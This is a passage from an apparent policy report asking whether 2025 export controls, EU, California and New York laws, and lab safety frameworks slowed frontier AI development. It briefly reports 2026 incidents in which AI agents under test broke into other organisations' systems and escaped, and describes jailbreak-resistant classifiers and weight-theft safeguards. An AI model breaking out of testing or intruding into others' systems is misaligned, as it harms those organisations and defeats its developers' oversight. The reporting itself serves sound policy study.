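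Two months probably understates the effect of the controls. Some buyers cannot get chips at all, which a price increase does not capture well, and Chinese companies might have spent more if Nvidia had been free to sell to them. Export controls also hold back the Chinese factories that might have filled the gap. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked the sale to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that, without that block, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have got its first such machine in 2019, would probably have bought many more, and could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. If so, China's weakness in chipmaking is partly a result of the export controls on machines, which began before those on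 chips.

By late 2025, the controls had probably set Chinese labs back by at least a couple of months, and perhaps by considerably more. RAND's claim that the controls "substantially slowed" China's progress is defensible for chipmaking but harder to establish for AI models.

### Whether scarcity helped

Others argue instead that the controls helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient and giving its chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the controls failed and argues for selling China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. Nvidia would gain from such sales, but the argument is still worth addressing.

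DeepSeek developed improvements, such as a way to save memory by compressing what a model stores about the text so far. V3's engineers also worked hard to get around the H800's slow connection. But an improvement helps a lab catch up only if its rivals can't use it, and DeepSeek publishes its methods. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect labs with little compute to innovate faster than labs with a lot, because testing ideas takes compute and most of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies that had plenty. Efficiency also doesn't remove the need for chips. A lab that learns to train a model with half the compute can still train a better one if it has twice as many chips, which is why DeepSeek wanted more.

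The argument that the controls help Chinese chipmakers is stronger, but it mostly concerns the future. Beijing has used its companies' demand to support Huawei, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. These efforts have so far produced far less than China needs, and through 2025 they did not come close to replacing the supply that the controls had cut off. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips.

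### China's progress and the world frontier

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, although The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* reported in December 2024 that some people expected Chinese companies to overtake American ones. A policy that delays Chinese models by two months, or even ten, therefore does not slow frontier development unless China would otherwise have taken the lead, which its smaller budgets make unlikely for this period.

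The controls could still have affected American developers in other ways. Weaker Chinese labs publish fewer ideas for American labs to borrow, which would slow the frontier slightly. Opponents of regulation in Washington also cited China's progress. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued instead that a larger lead would give American companies room to slow down. No American developer is known to have slowed down by the end of 2025 because the controls made it feel secure enough to do so.

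Diverting chips to American companies probably had a more direct effect, and it would have sped up the frontier. These companies have been short of chips, so they could buy most of those that Nvidia could not sell to China. By the AI Futures Project's figures, China has about 15% of the world's AI compute and the United States about 75%. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought 60% more compute for the same money. If all of it had come from the American supply, the shares would have been 24% and 66%, which means the controls gave American companies about 14% more compute. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that would bring the American frontier forward by about 18 days, or 0.7 of an ECI point, which is smaller than the error in a single model's score.

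## Frontier-model laws in the EU, California and New York, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that directly regulate developers of frontier models. Unlike the White House commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks, these laws carry fines. They mostly require developers to write plans, run tests and report results, and many of the duties begin only when a company sells a model. California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, whose duties would have begun before training, but the governor vetoed it.

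### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, and its duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The developer of such a model must document how it works, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

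Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are above the Act's threshold by Epoch AI's estimates. DeepSeek's V3 is below it, although it scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Commission can add models below the threshold to the category. A developer can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, but must follow the stricter rules while the Commission decides.

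Developers have to count all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. They can leave out failed experiments and, for a distilled model, the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. A company could therefore train a very large model for its own use and sell a distilled version that stays under the threshold, although the Commission could still designate that version.

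### Duties during training and at market entry

For a model above the threshold, the duties of the Act and of the voluntary code that accompanies it come at different stages:

| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Before the large pre-training run | Estimate the compute, and notify the Commission within two weeks if it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
| During training | Assess and reduce risks, and protect the model against theft; under the code, also run quick tests at set points |
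| Before sale in the EU | Complete the documentation and training-data summary, and appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere; under the code, also carry out a full risk assessment and report it to the Commission's AI Office |
| After sale begins | Monitor the model, report serious incidents and keep the assessment up to date |

None of these steps requires permission to train. A developer that expects to pass the threshold notifies the Commission and carries on.

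It is also unclear how far the duties apply during training. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers to assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. But the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The two provisions are consistent if a company that intends to sell a model in Europe must consider risks from its development, while a model kept for research is exempt. However, models used only inside a company are not always exempt, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as market entry, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to others.

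Whether the EU AI Act applies to models still being tested became a practical dispute in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubted that the Act applied even then. If regulators do not apply the Act to ordinary testing, it can do little to restrain a company that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one.

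### The Code of Practice

The Act describes its duties for systemic-risk models in a few broad phrases. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides the details. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

Much like the companies' safety frameworks, the code commits signatories to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Each company defines its own risk levels, adds a safety margin and makes the judgement itself. If the risks are too high, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

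Signatories must explain to the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable. They must also tell it how they plan to improve a model over the next six months and when they expect to reach the next level of risk, information that would not be in a report on a finished model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

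A signatory must finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before selling the model. A large pre-training run takes weeks or months, so a prepared developer can do this work within a normal training schedule. Outside testing is more likely than these deadlines to delay a release. The code requires it unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require outside testers, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called outside testing an obligation of the Act in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

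### Who signed, and what enforcement followed

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list.

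Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. On 18 July, Euronews (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta was still subject to the Act, but it gave up some advantages by refusing. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Because the Act applied to both Meta and the signatories, comparing their progress would reveal little about the effect of EU regulation.

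The duties carried no penalties for the rest of 2025 because the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. It offered to work with developers so they could launch models in Europe without delay, and promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers had until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance, and did not have to retrain them where this was impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

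Enforcement began slowly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* said the AI Office would normally try technical discussions with a company before using its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. More questions about the escaped agents followed that autumn. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations, though a spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information. Answering these requests takes lawyers' and engineers' time but does not stop a training run.

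### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans waited longer than Americans for several AI products, and companies often blamed EU law. These delays allow a useful comparison between a market where a product was on sale and one where it was not yet available.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Data protection |
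| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | No specific law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Withheld | – | Mainly data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |

Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Google in Europe, said in June 2023 that Google had not given it enough information about Bard. When Google launched the chatbot a month later, it gave users more information and more control over their data. Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment and wrote a licence that barred people and companies based in the EU from using its image-reading Llama models directly. It did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their features to competitors, and said that complying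 could weaken its users' privacy and security.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after all four launches or refusals, so they cannot have directly caused any of these delays. Worry about future rules may have influenced Meta. The EU had not yet passed the Act when Bard launched there.

The late launches did not hold up training either, because each company had already finished the product and was selling it or giving it away elsewhere. Of the three products that eventually arrived in Europe, Claude had the longest delay, at ten months. During that time Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, the first model to surpass GPT-4 in Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic may have lost some European revenue, but evidently not enough to keep it from the frontier.

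Two other European cases did affect training data. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta postponed its plan to train on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. It started using the posts in May 2025. In August 2024 the social network X, also under pressure from the Irish regulator, agreed to stop using some Europeans' posts to train xAI's Grok. Losing this data may have made both companies' models worse at European languages and topics. But the loss of a few hundred million people's posts did not force either company to shrink its largest training run. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B a month after its postponement, and xAI later trained Grok 3, the first model known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

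### SB 1047, the bill that began before training

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, so a state law there could apply to most of the leading developers. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered some expensive fine-tuned versions.

Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely, including by stopping its training. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released or used a model that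 carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have needed an annual independent audit, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities.

SB 1047 could therefore have delayed a training run. If a developer's chips were ready in March but its shutdown system wasn't ready until May, the run would have started two months late. The bill also clearly covered internal use, which the EU's Act covers only weakly. But it gave California no power to refuse permission for a run, and a developer that had its plan and security ready in time would have faced no delay.

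Opponents predicted much larger effects. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would hurt academic research and smaller companies that build on openly published models. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving the state, because it applied to any developer doing business in California. Anthropic had criticised an early version but concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill while his company xAI was preparing Grok 3.

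Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so nobody can check the forecasts against what happened. In the part of his veto message that CSIS quotes, he objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. DeepSeek released R1 less than four months after the veto, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 4% of the bill's compute threshold.

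Experts told CSIS that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, and that the EU's legislators had never considered requiring a shutdown system.

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead, and chose Li as one of its three leaders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with an emphasis on public information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents.

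Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

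New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
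|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan or framework | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Checks by companies renting out compute | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
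| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |

The final California and New York laws dropped the provisions most likely to stop a training run or a release. Legislators in both states also tried to keep a requirement for outside audits, but dropped it when the industry objected. The laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS reports that Illinois went further in 2026, approving a bill that requires outside evaluation.

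SB 53 goes somewhat beyond disclosure, because California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. A company that had promised to stop training at a danger threshold could in theory break the law by continuing. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused serious harm would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, which was at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

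### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that developers could not keep up with fifty sets of rules. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to achieve something similar by executive order. The order he signed in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

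Neither attempt could have changed the pace of frontier development in 2025. When the Senate voted, no state had a law in force like SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the moratorium would only have spared frontier developers future duties. It could have mattered later by preventing stricter laws, such as the one in Illinois.

### Costs, relocation and training just below the threshold

The laws started too late to have much effect in 2025. The EU's duties applied for the last five months of the year, without penalties, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Any effect before those dates would have come from companies preparing for the rules or changing their plans to avoid them.

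Compliance certainly costs money, but the public arguments relied on forecasts and complaints about legal uncertainty rather than measured costs. If a developer needed 50 extra staff at $400,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year, or 4% of the $500 million revenue threshold for SB 53's main duties. The share would be far smaller for companies with revenue in the billions. Compliance would matter more if it took up scarce researchers' time or delayed the release of a finished model while lawyers completed its documents. Outsiders cannot see either effect in a company's published accounts.

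Moving is a poor way for a company to escape these laws. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it does its research, and California's laws also reach developers outside the state. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in San Francisco when SB 53 took effect, but this is weak evidence that the law doesn't drive companies away, because Newsom had signed it only three months earlier. For a company that dislikes the EU's rules, keeping a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some Llama models, is easier than moving.

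The evidence on investment is just as thin. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. In September, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion. At least one European developer could evidently attract money under rules its chief executive had wanted to delay, but it might have raised more without them, and one company is weak evidence about the others.

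A compute threshold allows a more precise test, because if developers were shrinking models to avoid a law, an unusual number of models should fall just below the threshold. Most of the best-known models of 2023 and 2024 were well above the EU's threshold. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.0 Ultra used two to five times the threshold amount of compute, so their developers clearly did not shrink them to stay below it. However, all four came out before the Act entered into force, so they are weak evidence of how developers behaved once it applied.

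For the American threshold of 10²⁶, CSIS cites Epoch AI's count from May 2026 of three models above the line (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Another Epoch AI estimate puts GPT-4.5 below the line. Fifteen models below and three above might look like avoidance, but training runs that grow over time would produce the same pattern. What matters is how many models come very close to the line. If fifteen models were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the number within 10% of the threshold would be about

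15 × log₁₀(10/9) ≈ 0.7

Three or four models in that narrow band would therefore be suspicious. Public estimates are too rough to establish how many there are, since a model that Epoch AI places at half the threshold could be just above it or far below it. The developers have the exact figures and now report some of them to the EU in notifications that it keeps confidential.

### Chilled innovation or existing practice

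Critics say that such laws discourage innovation even if they forbid little. A developer unsure how a regulator will read a vague duty may delay a launch, avoid a risky project or spend money on lawyers. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is an example, and the dispute over whether the EU's Act covers models in testing shows that the uncertainty is real. The late European launches show that it can affect products, but not that it affected training, because the companies already had the models ready.

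Defenders reply that the laws mostly require what leading developers already do, so a developer that tests its models, writes a safety framework and publishes the results has little new work to do. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found a great deal of overlap between company safety frameworks and the EU's code. Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law that year and endorsed SB 53.

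This reply is more convincing for some companies than for others. CSIS also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 review, in which only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale threats such as bioterrorism. A law requiring such tests would create new work for the other four. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that the code would probably move companies towards safer practices, which implies that some were not already following them.

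The defence also limits how far anyone can claim that these laws slow frontier development. The more closely a law follows existing practice, the less it slows the companies that set the practice, and in 2025 those were largely the companies at the frontier. Such a law may still keep them from dropping a safeguard when competition gets harder. SB 53 does this only partly, because it requires a company like Anthropic to publish a framework and explain any change to it, but not to keep a promise to pause.

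## What companies did when models reached the thresholds in 2025

At the start of 2025, the leading companies still rated all their models below the thresholds at which their safety frameworks required stronger safeguards. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that they thought might be at or near a threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. All three added safeguards, and none reported stopping a training run.

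### What Anthropic's tests could not rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. By then, its policy set the threshold for weapons at the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better on the relevant tests than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic could no longer rule the ability out. The policy required the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

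One test measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *Primers • Claude 4*, an unofficial summary, reports that the group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, which is below the limit of 2.8. However, an error of 11% would have been enough to hide a breach, and groups this small can easily produce an error that large.

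The other evidence was mixed. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding of "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also its finding that the model made critical errors that would have defeated many real attempts. A good written plan is also a long way from a working weapon. Ho and Berg (2025) took up that problem three weeks later in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

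After more testing, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high and still could not show that it was low.

### What the classifiers did and cost

The main new protection against misuse was a set of "constitutional classifiers", separate language models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote a description of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, generated artificial conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

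Anthropic wanted above all to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on almost any question. The company's policy required safeguards to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, rather than blocking every path. The company expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than about 10–20% of days.

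In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. The classifiers on Opus 4 may have been easier to beat, because they were smaller and Anthropic had aimed for fewer mistaken refusals. However, the version Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 98.3% of a collection of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack.

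Anthropic described the extra computation for Opus 4 only as "moderate". For the research version, it reported in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that computation rose by 23.7% and that an additional 38 in every 10,000 harmless requests were mistakenly refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says such increases limited the practical use of the first generation. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a newer version on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This version would have refused about 5 in 10,000 requests, and Anthropic estimated that it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Opus 4.

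The classifiers use extra computing power when models answer customers, not during training, but Anthropic needs chips for both. If a fifth of the company's chips were serving Opus 4, the research version of the classifiers would have taken up another 4.7% of its chips, and the newer version about 0.2%. The classifiers may therefore have slowed research slightly in 2025, though Anthropic has not published the figures to check this, and any such effect had mostly disappeared by the following year.

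### Security, and a change eight days before launch

The other half of ASL-3 was protecting the model's weights from theft. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and that access expired automatically. Company laptops ran only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take 23 days. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary and did not publish them.

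About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range the company had expected ASL-3 to require. Anthropic said its new checks on code changes did not significantly slow its engineers. The controls changed how its researchers accessed the model weights, but staff could still use Opus 4 in their own work.

Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covered. Anthropic explained that the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Insiders counted as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

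Critics pointed out that this might describe a large share of the technical staff. Hackers also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not protected against its own employees may not be well protected against criminals. The timing made critics suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it found that it needed ASL-3. Anthropic called the revision minor, and its policy still required protection against employees without such access.

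Karnofsky's later account suggests another explanation, that staff had never agreed on what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even technical employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If that reading of the old wording was correct, Anthropic would have needed more time to meet it, and the revision may have prevented a delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because Anthropic has not said when it concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 or what protection it had in place then.

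Anthropic had also changed an earlier commitment. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 and write tests for it before training an ASL-3 model. When a journalist asked about this on launch day, a spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated, that the October 2024 version had changed how the levels worked, and that Anthropic could not change its policy without board approval. Anthropic later pointed out that the current policy did say which abilities would require ASL-4, and it had concluded that Opus 4 did not need that level. But the policy no longer contained the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had promised. Writing them might have taken researchers' time, so dropping the requirement removed another possible cause of delay.

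### Whether Opus 4 was late

Anthropic reported no delay to the training or release of Opus 4. It was already building the ASL-3 classifiers in October 2024, seven months before the launch. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model whatever the tests showed. While the company was finishing the safeguards, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said, "We really don't want to impact customers" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

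Anthropic had little time to hold back a finished Opus 4. The model's training data included public web text up to March 2025, according to Anthropic, and the launch came between seven and twelve weeks after that data ended. In that time Anthropic also had to finish training and run its tests. OpenAI had waited about seven months to release GPT-4 after it finished training. Anthropic also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without ASL-3 safeguards. If security work had been delaying Opus 4, Anthropic could have released Sonnet 4 first, although companies often prefer to launch related models together.

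A delay of a week or two remains possible, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its researchers stopped work on later models. The company released an improved version, Opus 4.1, 75 days after Opus 4.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky has given the most detailed inside account of the policy's effects. He has designed such policies and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so he had reasons to say both that the old policy had been useful and that it needed changing.

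He credits the policy with making Claude much harder to jailbreak. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of the pressure the policy created. Running the classifiers required many departments to cooperate, from the engineers who kept them fast and cheap to the staff who dealt with wrongly blocked customers and with other companies that sold access to Claude. Busy people with other priorities helped because the policy had made this a public goal of the whole company. But he is unsure whether protecting against this particular danger was worth the effort.

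He thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and work harder to protect its model weights, but he worries that it neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and the safeguards would then have to withstand state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with a similar effect. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

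His testimony about this pressure is somewhat credible because it embarrasses his employer. But it also supports his case for removing the pledge, since a company under less pressure might judge its models more honestly. The pressure also shows that the pledge had some force. If nobody had expected Anthropic to honour it, the company would have had much less to lose by declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

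Anthropic's later decisions fit his description of the problem, though they do not show that anyone gave in to it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had earlier applied the full set of stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it was unsure whether that model had crossed the weapons threshold.

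Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy had not made people sacrifice all their other objectives to safety. He thought it worked mostly by making certain goals public, so that missing them would embarrass the company. Anthropic was willing to keep the safeguards it had already built. Williams and Freund note that the policy's 2026 version commits the company to at least ASL-3 protection for models above its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

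### OpenAI's revised framework

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, five weeks before Opus 4 came out. The new version dropped the low and medium ratings and kept two thresholds, high and critical. These applied to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, but no longer to persuasion. The framework required adequate safeguards before OpenAI released a model with high capability, and also during development if the model had critical capability. OpenAI promised to halt development of a critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

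These limits closely resembled the old ones and still let OpenAI use models to speed up its own research considerably. A model would reach the high level for self-improvement if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI would then have to improve its security but could continue development. Development had to stop only at the critical level. One way for a model to reach that level was to make a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

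OpenAI also added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause resembles an exception Anthropic had added six months earlier. OpenAI's clause makes a long wait for safeguards less likely, because a less careful rival's release could lower the standard OpenAI had to meet. OpenAI did not announce any use of the clause in 2025.

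### ChatGPT agent and the postponed open-weight model

OpenAI first treated a system as high-capability in biology on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks by browsing the web and using a computer. Like Anthropic, it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. It used a classifier to identify conversations about biology and a second model to judge whether the answers were dangerous, and it could ban users who repeatedly sought help causing harm.

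OpenAI had warned in June that it expected its coming models to reach this level, so it had time to prepare. It began giving customers access on the day of the announcement and reported no delay. Three weeks later it launched GPT-5 and gave the model's reasoning version the same rating. The rating changed the safeguards on both products but did not restrict OpenAI's own research or lead to any known interruption of training.

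OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, is the clearest case of a safety delay with known dates. OpenAI could not easily correct the model after release, because users could keep the original and remove its safeguards. On 11 July, Sam Altman said OpenAI was postponing the following week's planned release to allow more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 18 to 22 days later than planned. It had also missed an earlier target of June, but Altman attributed that delay to an unexpected research result.

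In testing, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to imitate what a malicious user might do, and found that even this version did not reach the high level. The company may also have had commercial reasons to wait, since Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's announcement. Even if safety explains all of the delay, the delay did not slow frontier development, because OpenAI already had stronger models on sale and released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss.

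### Months of testing cut to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for risks, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, which OpenAI released five days after the article. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

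OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had thoroughly tested its models for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true, because automated tests can repeat thousands of known questions overnight but are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to test for. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had done so in a relatively short time.

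OpenAI had shown results from an earlier version of o3 in December 2024, almost four months before the release. A long gap before release is therefore poor evidence of careful testing, because outside testers can still get very little time with the final version.

If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI's testing delayed releases less in 2025 than it had in 2023. At a pace of 14 ECI points a year, cutting the time between training and release from seven months to one would raise the frontier by a one-time 7 points on charts that date models by release, even if development did not speed up.

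### Google DeepMind's early warnings

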